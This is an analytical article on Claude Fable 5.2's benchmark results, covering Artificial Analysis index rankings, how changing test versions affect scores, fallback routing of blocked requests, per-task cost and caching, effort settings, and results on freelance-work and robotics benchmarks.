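Some of the rankings imply minimum scores. Only Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on HLE-Diamond, so both must have reached at least the 68% that Opus 5.5 scored in October. Fable 5.2 therefore improved on Fable 5.1's 60% by at least eight percentage points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6.2 Astra must have at least matched GPT-6 Astra's 63%. Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on that test but may have used different settings, so the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra is unknown.

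First place on CritPt is weaker evidence than first place on the much larger HLE-Diamond, because a lead of two or three physics problems could easily be due to chance.

#### The exception on office work

Mowshowitz reported that Opus 5.5 still led Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis confirms this on its leaderboard, which rates Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Fable 5.2 at 1781. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for simpler, everyday work, is ahead of both at 1811.

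On the conventional Elo scale, Opus 5.5's 15-point lead over Fable 5.2 means winning about 52% of comparisons, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap. But Opus 5.5 also leads by 21 points when both run at xhigh effort and by 5 at high effort. Leading at all three settings is stronger evidence of a small real advantage than any one result, although all three results come from the same 91 tasks. Mowshowitz pointed out that Opus 5.5 kept its edge where a judge evaluates the finished work, as on AA-Briefcase.

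The difference of 15 Elo points changes the index by only 0.1 points, so Fable 5.2's whole six-point lead over Opus 5.5 comes from the other eight tests. It leads on those by an average of about seven percentage points, using the index's weights.

AA-Briefcase matters much more in the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is not among the top 15 entries on the test's leaderboard. The fifteenth entry has 1653 Elo points, so Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by at least 128, which is worth almost one index point. About a third of Fable 5.2's three-point overall lead comes from this test. If AA-Briefcase were removed and the other tests' weights scaled up to compensate, Fable 5.2 would have about 65 points and GPT-6.2 Astra almost 63.

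GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate at max effort was 59%, so it earned only about two of the five index points available for non-hallucination.

### What "Max, Default Fallback" means

Artificial Analysis lists the tested model as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)". "Max" is the effort setting. "Default Fallback" means that older models answer Fable 5.2's blocked requests, so the score of 65 belongs to Fable 5.2 and those models together. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same label on the AA-Briefcase leaderboard, while the entries from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot do not.

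How often fallback occurs depends heavily on the test. When Fable 5 came out in June, it sent 9% of the questions in each of Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience to Opus 4.8, but only 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, which tests office work from 44 occupations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Academic questions touch on biology and chemistry far more often than office work does, which probably explains most of the difference.

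For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis instead reported the fallback models' share of all output tokens across the index, which was about 4%. This doesn't show whether fallback became rarer, since blocked questions vary in how many tokens they need. The listing for Fable 5.2 gives neither figure. Anthropic's 55% reduction in wrongly blocked prompts suggests a lower rate, but version 5 of the index also added life sciences research tasks, which are more likely to trigger the biology classifier.

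The listing gives no score for Fable 5.2 alone. A rough calculation shows how much could depend on the rule, if fallback affects 4% of the work, measured by index weight:

- If the substitute model scores three points lower than Fable 5.2 on that work, fallback costs Fable 5.2 about 0.1 index points. Opus 5, one of the substitutes, was three points behind Fable 5.1 in September.
- If the substitute scores 25 points lower, the cost is one index point.
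- If Artificial Analysis counted every blocked request as a failure instead, Fable 5.2 would lose about 2.6 points and be roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evaluators of Fable 5 ran into this problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, and at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered in its place. Its standing dropped significantly when evaluators scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

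The best rule depends on the purpose. The score of 65 is useful to customers who leave fallback on. A researcher who wants to know what the underlying model can do would need a run without the safeguards. Counting refusals as failures treats a blocked question as one the model couldn't answer, and leaving out the blocked questions could also skew the score, because they may be harder or easier than the rest.

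### Testing before release

Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis early access to Fable 5.1. It had done the same with Fable 5 in June, and in July Artificial Analysis tested all five effort settings of Opus 5 before that model's release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The listing for Fable 5.2 does not mention early access. The score was public within two days of the release, but this doesn't prove that testing began before the release, because an average index task took the model 44 minutes and an evaluator can run many tasks at once.

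Early access creates a modest conflict of interest, because the evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill for future access. The developer also learns its score before deciding how to present the model. However, the grading is the same before and after a release, and Artificial Analysis has published unwelcome findings about models it tested early. It put Fable 5.1's 20% higher cost per task in the same headline as its first place, and reported in the article that the model had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5 (72.6% compared with 63.6%).

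Artificial Analysis also has close ties to at least one developer besides Anthropic. The day after Fable 5.2 came out, it announced a benchmark it was launching with Google DeepMind.

### Why 66 in September does not beat 65 in November

Fable 5.2 scored 65, which is 15 points more than Fable 5.1's best result on almost identical tests. Fable 5.1 scored 50, at xhigh effort, when Artificial Analysis tested it on version 5.0 of the index. Its score of 66 in September, the highest that Artificial Analysis had measured at the time, came from a different version.

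The scores of models that did not change show what the new tests did:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | – |

All five models lost between 8 and 14 points from version 4.1.1 to version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra then gained four points while Fable 5.1 lost another three. In eight weeks, Fable 5.1 went from five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to level with it, then to seven points behind.

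GPT-6 Astra rose in rank even though its score fell. In early September it scored 61 points and was behind four models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Fable 5.1 announcement two days earlier. On version 5 of the index, it scored 57 and was behind only Opus 5.5.

#### What changed from version to version

This history comes from the changelog in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and the launch articles. The last column shows how much of the index's weight was on tests with unpublished tasks or answers.

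| Version | Start | Added or upgraded | Removed | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | New AI judge for three tests; updated τ³-Banking | – | 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase; GDP.pdf; corrected AA-LCR | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | AutomationBench-AA; Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking; Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45% |
| 5.0 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0; Terminal-Bench-Science; HLE-Diamond; CritPt v2 hard subset; AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA; SciCode; AA-LCR; Humanity's Last Exam; original CritPt | 60% |
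| 5.0.1 | November | New grading for CritPt | – | 60% |

τ³-Banking tests customer support at a simulated financial company, SciCode tests scientific programming, AA-LCR tests reasoning over long documents, and GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions. Two smaller updates between versions 4.3 and 5.0 brought in newer judge models and a new method of fitting the Elo ratings.

None of the nine tests behind Fable 5.1's score of 66 appears unchanged in version 5. Revised or harder editions of four of them (Terminal-Bench, CritPt, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam) make up 45% of the new version's weight. Five tests that were not in version 4.1.1 make up the other 55%.

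Replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0 by itself took almost four points off Fable 5.1's index score, although the model's ability to use a terminal had not changed. Fable 5.1 solved 91.4% of the tasks in version 2.1 and 52.0% of those in version 4.0, and the benchmark counts for 10% of the index.

#### The case for changing the tests

Artificial Analysis gave its main reasons for changing the index when it released version 4.2. It dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models scored too high for the test to separate them. It also wanted more private material and tasks closer to real work. It said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent model launches, but that models were now improving too quickly to wait for version 5. It described version 4.3 as another part of the same plan, brought forward.

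When leading models score 90% or more on some of an index's tests, the index shows smaller differences between them. Version 5 spreads models out more. The gap between Sonnet 5.5's scores at low and max effort grew from 20 points under version 4.3 to 29 under version 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol's gap doubled from 10 points to 20.

#### The objection to changing them

New tests can change the ranking even when the models stay the same, so whoever chooses the tests influences which model wins. The timing of version 4.2 strengthens this objection. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, had only tied with its much cheaper predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.2 came out the next day and put GPT-6 Astra four points ahead.

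The two tests added that day explain only part of the gap. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, worth roughly 0.6 index points by the current conversion, and by five percentage points on GDP.pdf, worth 0.5. The rest must have come from the new weights, the removal of GPQA Diamond and the grading changes.

By October, Artificial Analysis had removed GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, SciCode and AA-LCR from the index. GPT-6 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on all four, while Fable 5.1 had held the highest score on two of them, GDPval-AA and SciCode.

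None of this shows that Artificial Analysis meant to help OpenAI. It had introduced AA-Briefcase in June, before GPT-6 Astra was publicly released, and it says it had been working on version 5 for months. The first leader under version 5 was an Anthropic model. But an evaluator that revises its tests soon after a surprising result can't easily show that it would have made the same revision after an expected one. Publishing a revision schedule in advance would largely answer this objection, as would scoring a broad group of models on both the old and new versions.

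Fable 5.2's first place is less open to this criticism because Artificial Analysis set the tests and weights of version 5 before the model came out, and has since changed only details of the grading.

#### The gap to open-weight models

With version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) grew from three points to 12. Opus 5.5 had 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. That gap counts Kimi as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, had 32 points, 26 behind Opus 5.5.

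The choice of tests contributed a lot to the wider gap. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 25 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 31 on HLE-Diamond. These two results make up almost seven of the 12 points, and Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index.

Part of the increase also comes from the way version 5 spreads all models out. But the gap quadrupled, while the distances between effort settings grew only by a factor of 1.5 for Sonnet 5.5 and 2 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Because of rounding, the earlier gap of three points could have been closer to four, but even then it would have tripled. The new tests seem to have exposed weaknesses in open-weight models that the old ones missed.

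Fable 5.2's score of 65 is about 19 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch score. Unlike the earlier increase in the gap, this one comes from a better model at the top rather than from new tests.

### The Progress Index

Along with version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index. It places models on one continuous scale, which makes it possible to compare models released years apart even if they took different tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots the index against release dates and shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting.

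The method is item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who have sat different exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test at the same time. In a common form, the expected score is:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

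Suppose an older model with an ability of 1 takes an easy test (b = 0) and a hard one (b = 2), with a set to 1 for both. It scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A newer model takes only the hard test and scores 73%. The older model's two results show how much harder the second test is, so the formula gives the newer model an ability of 3, even though each model's first published result was 73%. Comparing Fable 5.1's 66 with Fable 5.2's 65 is misleading in the same way.

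*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) developed a similar approach for whole benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses it in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the distance between two models' scores is meaningful. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates.

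The approach works only if enough models have been tested on both the old and new versions. Globaia, which charts AI progress on its website, switched to Epoch AI's index in November because version 5 of the Intelligence Index covered only the newest models and could no longer show the years since 2023. Artificial Analysis can still link versions of its index through models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which have results on both sets of tests.

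The method's main weakness is that it uses a single ability scale, so a model's position is a compromise between different strengths. It has to rank either Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra above the other, although Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead on the version 4.1.1 tests and GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead on the version 5 tests. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore not carry over to the Progress Index, which draws on a wider range of tests and does not have to give AA-Briefcase 15% of the weight.

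## What the top score cost in money, time and tokens

At max effort, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and was the most expensive of the 73 models that Artificial Analysis compares on cost. An average index task cost $26.54 and took 44.1 minutes. The median time for comparable models was 12.9 minutes, and only one model was slower.

Fable 5.2 was expensive to run on the index because its token prices are four times the median and it used a lot of tokens. Over the whole index, it generated 275 million output tokens, nearly four times the median of 72.8 million, and processed 28.3 billion input tokens, about 100 for every output token.

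The table below shows prices in dollars per million tokens. The Claude prices are from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), and the OpenAI prices are from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Cache write (5 min) | Fast mode (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 0.20 | 10 | 16 / 80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 | 12.50 | – |
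| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 5 | 8 / 40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | 0.40 | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 | – | – | – |

Customers who need their data processed in the United States pay Anthropic 10% more for Fable 5.2's input and output. Subscribers instead pay a fixed fee and have a weekly limit. On the Pro plan and standard Team seats, they can use up to half of that limit on Fable, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026).

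### How the bill adds up

The 275 million output tokens cost $11,000 at $40 per million. The cost of the input depends on caching, in which the developer stores text the model has already processed and charges much less to reuse it. Without caching, 28.3 billion input tokens at $8 per million would cost $226,400. If every input token were charged at the cache price of $0.20 per million, the bill would be $5,660, the lowest possible. The listing's 98% cache discount would give about $4,500, but that percentage is rounded up from 97.5%.

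The true bill lies between these extremes, because text must be stored in the cache before the model can read it from there. Storing text for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input. The middle rows below assume that all input not read from the cache is new text stored at this price.

| Share of input read from cache | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
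| None | $226,400 | $11,000 | $237,400 |
| 90% | $33,400 | $11,000 | $44,400 |
| 95% | $19,500 | $11,000 | $30,500 |
| 99% | $8,400 | $11,000 | $19,400 |
| All | $5,700 | $11,000 | $16,700 |

A drop in the cached share from 99% to 95% would add as much to the bill as everything Fable 5.2 wrote.

Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task by averaging the cost within each of the nine tests and weighting those averages as it weights the scores, rather than dividing this total by the number of tasks. If 95% of the input came from the cache, a plain average over the index's 5,156 items would be about $6, compared with the weighted figure of $26.54. The plain average is lower because 4,000 of those items are short questions from AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which make up only a quarter of the index. The long agentic tests have far fewer tasks and much more weight. In Anthropic's own tests,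 Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task on FrontierCode at max effort. At a weight of 15%, a cost like that would contribute $6.71, a quarter of the $26.54.

### Caching in agentic tasks

A language model has no built-in memory of the earlier steps of a task, so at each step the harness sends it the whole record so far: the instructions, the files the model has opened, the commands it has run and their results.

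Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. After 100 steps, the record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read 10.1 million tokens in total because it rereads the whole record at each step. Without caching, Fable 5.2's input would cost $80.80. With caching, storing the 200,000 new tokens costs $2.00 and rereading the other 9.9 million costs $1.98, for a total of $3.98, or 95% less.

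Even with caching, the cost rises faster than the number of steps. A task with 200 such steps would cost $11.96, three times as much as one with 100.

Delays can also raise the cost. If the model starts a calculation that outlasts the cache, the harness has to send the record again at the higher price. For a record of 100,000 tokens, that step would cost $1.00 instead of $0.02. Developers can pay $16 per million tokens to store text for an hour, which is cheaper if long pauses are common.

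Anthropic cut the cache price for Fable 5.1 from $1 to $0.25 in September. Artificial Analysis calculated that the model would have cost about $5.16 per index task without the cut, instead of $3.76. Most of the savings came from agentic tests.

### How the cost doubled while prices fell

Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per task as Fable 5.1, which cost $13.04 at max effort when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the index. The two figures are comparable because both come from the same nine tests with the same weights, at max effort and with the default fallback. Version 5.0.1 changed the grading of CritPt, which can alter a model's score but not the number of tokens it uses.

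The September figure of $3.76 is not comparable, because the index then had shorter tasks. It did not yet include AA-Briefcase, for example. In July, Fable 5 cost $22.30 per task on that test, according to Artificial Analysis, but $3.14 per task on the index as a whole. At its present weight of 15%, AA-Briefcase would have added $3.35 to the index's cost per task.

All of Fable's token prices fell by 20% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. If Fable 5.2 had used as many tokens of each kind as 5.1, a task would have cost $10.43. It cost about 2.5 times that, so Fable 5.2 used about 2.5 times as many tokens, weighted by price. The score at max effort rose from 49 to 65.

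In September, Fable 5.1 also cost more per task than its predecessor, by 20%, despite the cheaper cache. It used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. A customer budgeting from the price list would have expected savings both times. Whether a given customer pays more depends on the effort setting and the work, since a model that runs longer on research problems may not run longer on a short email.

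### Time and fast mode

Fable 5.2 is slow to finish tasks because it does more work on each one, even though it generates tokens faster than Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis measured 103 output tokens per second for Fable 5.2 and 69 for Fable 5.1 at the same effort. That increase is larger than the "up to 30%" that Anthropic advertises, although speeds also vary with server load.

By a rough estimate, output accounts for at most about 41% of the $26.54, and input accounts for the rest, even after the cache discount. If Fable 5.2 wrote without pause for 44.1 minutes at 103 tokens per second, it would produce about 273,000 tokens, which would cost $10.90. The estimate assumes that Artificial Analysis weights time and cost in the same way.

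For someone waiting at a screen, the time until the answer begins matters more. At max effort, it is about 232 seconds. Most of that time is spent reasoning, and at the measured speed it is long enough to generate about 24,000 tokens. Lower effort can make the wait much shorter. Fable 5.1 at low effort began its answer after 2.27 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*.

Fast mode makes Fable 5.2 generate text up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price. At best, it would cut an average index task from 44.1 minutes to 17.6. The task would cost about $53 if the cache prices also double, so the customer would pay about $1 extra for each minute saved, or $60 an hour. That is cheap if a well-paid engineer can't continue without the result, and Mowshowitz calls it a "remarkably good deal", but the extra speed has no benefit for a job that runs overnight.

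### The cost frontier

Several models come within ten points of Fable 5.2 for a small fraction of its cost:

| Model at max effort | Index score | Cost per task | Fable 5.2's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | 21 |
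| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | $13.04 | 2.0 |

The costs of the four older models are from the launch of version 5, but the score for Opus 5.5 is current. The cost of GPT-6.2 Sol is derived from Artificial Analysis's statement that the model matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the runner-up on the index, has the same input and output prices as Fable 5.2, but its cache reads cost twice as much. Its cache reads are 60% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's, and its other tokens are 20% cheaper. If it used as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra did, it would cost between $2.50 and $5.00 per task.

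Artificial Analysis plots score against cost and draws a line, called a Pareto frontier, through the models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. A customer who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose a model off the frontier. GPT-6 Astra is no longer on it because GPT-6.2 Sol has the same score and is much cheaper. Fable 5.1 at max effort is not on it either, because GPT-6.2 Sol scores higher and is cheaper.

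By 17 November, OpenAI's models occupied most of the frontier for score and cost, and the only other companies on it were Anthropic and Meta. Fable 5.2 would be on it even at $1,000 per task, because no model scores higher. For the same reason, it is on the frontier for score and output tokens, where it was the only model from a company other than OpenAI. Its place on the cost frontier means that a customer who wants a score of 65 can't get it for less, but doesn't show whether the last few points are worth the money.

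### Lower effort settings

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the effort setting affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before returning to the user. With each extra step, the model rereads a longer record of the session, so the cost can rise steeply near the top of the effort range.

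Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2, the technical report published with the model, gives the model's cost and score on FrontierCode at several settings. The table shows these next to Fable 5.1's results on the whole index.

| Effort | Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode | Cost per FrontierCode task | Fable 5.1 on the index | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | – | – | 38 | $4.47 |
| Medium | – | – | 43 | – |
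| High | 45.3% | $6.72 | 47 | – |
| Xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 | 50 | $10.85 |
| Max | 45.7% | $44.70 | 49 | $13.04 |

In both cases, the best score came at xhigh. On FrontierCode, max effort cost more than three times as much as xhigh and scored 3.4 percentage points lower. This is good evidence against paying for max effort on this kind of programming. With only 132 tasks, though, the drop could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that extra work makes the model worse.

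High effort looks like the best value for Fable 5.2, because it nearly matches Opus 5.5's best result (45.5%) at $6.72 per task, compared with $12.82 for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token for ordinary input and output and the same for cache reads, so it must have used only about a quarter to a half as many tokens.

In *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), the French technology site LeMagIT judged that the model is worth using only in its high-effort mode and is less effective at medium and low. The FrontierCode results support the first claim, though xhigh may justify its price on hard problems and max probably does not.

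The evidence against the lower settings is less direct because it comes from Fable 5.1. At low effort, Fable 5.1 scored 38 for $4.47, whereas Opus 5.5 scored 35 for $0.98. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27, a higher score at a lower cost than Fable 5.1 achieved at any setting. Fable 5.2 is a much stronger model and may do better at low effort. But GPT-6.2 Sol already scores 57 for about $0.94 per task, so to reach the cost frontier at low effort, Fable 5.2 has to either cost less than that or score more than 57.

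### Anthropic's advice on choosing a model

Beyond its general advice to start most everyday work with Opus 5.5, Anthropic gives developers more specific guidance, as Mowshowitz reports:

- **Most tasks:** Opus 5.5 at medium effort.
- **Well-defined everyday work:** Sonnet 5.5, at low or medium effort if a person is waiting for the reply.
- **Simple work in large volumes,** such as sorting messages into categories: Haiku 5.5.
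- **The hardest technical projects** in coding, finance and science: Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's *Claude models explained* recommends nearly the opposite: starting with the most intelligent generally available model and using the effort setting to control the cost, because a more capable model often costs less per task even when its tokens cost more. Fable 5.2's result at high effort on FrontierCode is an example.

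The two recommendations suit different work. A stronger model saves money when a weaker one would need many attempts or a long search to get the same result. If Opus 5.5 can easily do a job at medium effort, Fable 5.2 can save few steps, and its higher token prices make it more expensive. Mowshowitz adds that people who use few tokens may reasonably ignore this, since choosing a model for every task takes attention worth more than the savings.

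#### When a higher success rate repays the price

A more expensive model pays for itself if

value of a success × increase in success rate > increase in cost per task

The value of a success may be what the finished work is worth, or what a person would charge to do the task after the model fails. The next table shows the value at which each upgrade breaks even under this rule. It treats one point on the index as one percentage point of success, which is only roughly right because some of the tests give partial credit or use Elo ratings.

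| Upgrade | Extra points | Extra cost | Break-even value of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole index, max effort** | | | |
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | 6 | $16.50 | $275 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol to Fable 5.2 | 8 | $25.60 | $320 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra to Fable 5.2 | 3 | $21.50–$24 | $720–$800 |
| **FrontierCode** | | | |
| Opus 5.5 at max to Fable 5.2 at xhigh | 3.6 | $1.37 | $38 |
| Fable 5.2 at high to Fable 5.2 at xhigh | 3.8 | $7.47 | $197 |

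If fixing a failure by Opus 5.5 would cost a company more than $275, the price of two hours and 45 minutes of skilled work at $100 an hour, Fable 5.2 is worth its price even at max effort. But with a standard error of 1.5 points, the true lead over Opus 5.5 could be between three and nine points, which puts the break-even value between about $180 and $550. The FrontierCode differences are even less certain.

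Customers can often do better by using both models. If Opus 5.5 tries every task first and Fable 5.2 tries only the 41% that Opus 5.5 fails, the average cost per task is $10.04 + 0.41 × $26.54, or about $20.90. That is less than using Fable 5.2 for everything, and the success rate should be at least as high, because Opus 5.5 will solve some tasks that Fable 5.2 would not. With GPT-6.2 Sol first, the average falls to about $12.40. These figures are somewhat low, since the tasks the first model fails are probably longer and more expensive than average.

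The method also depends on recognising failures easily. A programmer can run tests on new code, but a mistake in a market analysis may go unnoticed until someone has acted on it. When checking is difficult, starting with the stronger model makes more sense. Franzen describes an arrangement that avoids some of this problem. A cheaper model does the work and consults Fable 5.2 when it gets stuck, though it must still detect when it needs help.

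## How Fable 5.2 did on other benchmarks

The break-even values in the cost comparison are based on equating one index point with one percentage point of success on a job. The Remote Labor Index measures success on paid jobs directly, and Fable 5.2's lead there is much larger than on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead on several other tests.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture and video. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark with 240 projects. The best agent at the time succeeded on six of them (2.5%).

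Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9%, according to *“话痨”Fable 5.2*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. On 240 projects, 41.3% would be 99 successes, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 is then almost five times the standard error of the difference, even if the two models' results are uncorrelated. Under the same assumption, its lead over Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

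Mowshowitz wrote that this result alone establishes that Fable 5.2 "can importantly handle previously impossible tasks". The gain is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the tasks were impossible before. Opus 5.5 might complete some of the projects it failed if given a second attempt or a higher effort setting.

The median project in the original set paid $200. By the break-even rule, a success rate 20 points higher is worth about $40 per project, so a client should prefer Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 if the extra running cost is less than that. The client would still have to check all the work, because Fable 5.2's work falls short of the professional's on 59% of projects.

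Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This is compatible with the freelance result, since few employers would keep someone whose work was good enough only 41% of the time.

### Anthropic's launch table

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it published a table comparing the new models with their rivals. Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 leads on 13 of the table's 15 rows, by Franzen's count. The table below gives some of the main comparisons.

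| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 69.9% | – | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | about 21% | about 21% | – |
| Business automation | 51.4% | – | – | 53.9% |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1785 | 1800 | – | – |

The new models lead every line except business automation, where Gemini 4 Carbon is first, and the Elo rating on AA-Briefcase, where Opus 5.5 is first.

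On FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis measured 46% for Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, both within a point of the figures in Anthropic's table. These outside results are a check on Anthropic's figures, since a developer that reports its rivals' scores could choose test conditions that make the rivals look weak.

The comparison with Carbon on the same test is less even because Fable 5.2 ran at xhigh effort and Carbon at medium. Fable 5.2 gained 3.8 points between high and xhigh, and two gains of that size would bring Carbon to 48.7%, almost level with Fable 5.2. Google's effort settings may not correspond to Anthropic's, so this only illustrates how much the setting could matter.

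The table also predates GPT-6.2 Astra, so it supports Fable 5.2's lead only over the models available on 9 November.

Mythos 5.2 has the best reported results in cybersecurity and protein design. On one of the security tests, CyScenarioBench, Anthropic and OpenAI used different sets of tasks, so Mythos 5.2's lead there over OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is weak evidence that it is the better model.

#### Progress since Fable 5.1

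DoNews gives percentage scores for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on eight tests. The last column shows the share of the gap between Fable 5.1's score and 100% that Fable 5.2 closed.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart reading | 44.8% | 73.4% | 52% |
| RoboDojo (simulated robot) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6% | 74.6% | 46% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 35% |
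| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 25% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 49.1% | 25% |
| AA-Briefcase (percentage score) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 12% |

The figures only partly support DoNews's conclusion that Fable 5.2 improved most on long tasks with many tools and hardly at all on questions that a model can answer in one turn. The second-largest gain in percentage points was on chart reading, which is not usually a long task. The smallest gain was on AA-Briefcase, whose office tasks are long. The gain on OSWorld was only 5.8 points, but that is about a third of the 16.5 points by which Fable 5.1 fell short of a perfect score.

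#### An exercise with expert teams

Anthropic's system card also describes a biology exercise in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 on open-ended research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings. Graders estimated that reproducing the Mythos 5.2 submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

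The improvement over Opus 5.5 agrees with the index, but the graders found a weakness that tests with fixed answers wouldn't reveal. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant papers and overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. A model can score well on CritPt or Terminal-Bench-Science without having to decide which ideas are worth pursuing.

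### Robot control

RoboDojo tests control of two-armed robots on 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones. The model receives information about the scene only through cameras, and it has to detect and correct any movement that goes wrong. The benchmark scores precision, memory, long sequences of actions, response to freely worded instructions and generalisation.

Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the simulated tasks. It outperformed the other leading models on the same harness and most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained the model for some of the robotics tasks it can now do.

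DoNews' *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026), an article on the robotics industry, gives two reasons for caution. Anthropic gave no scores for the 18 physical tasks, where dust, reflections and uneven surfaces can cause problems that a simulation leaves out. Fable 5.2 is also too slow to control a grip directly. A robot hand has to adjust its force 20 to 100 times a second to stop an object from slipping, but the model issues only one or two instructions a second. In an outside test, a language model played a board game with a physical arm, and pieces fell or landed off target 14 times. Fable 5.2 could still be used in a robot if a separate, faster controller managed the grip while the model planned the movements.

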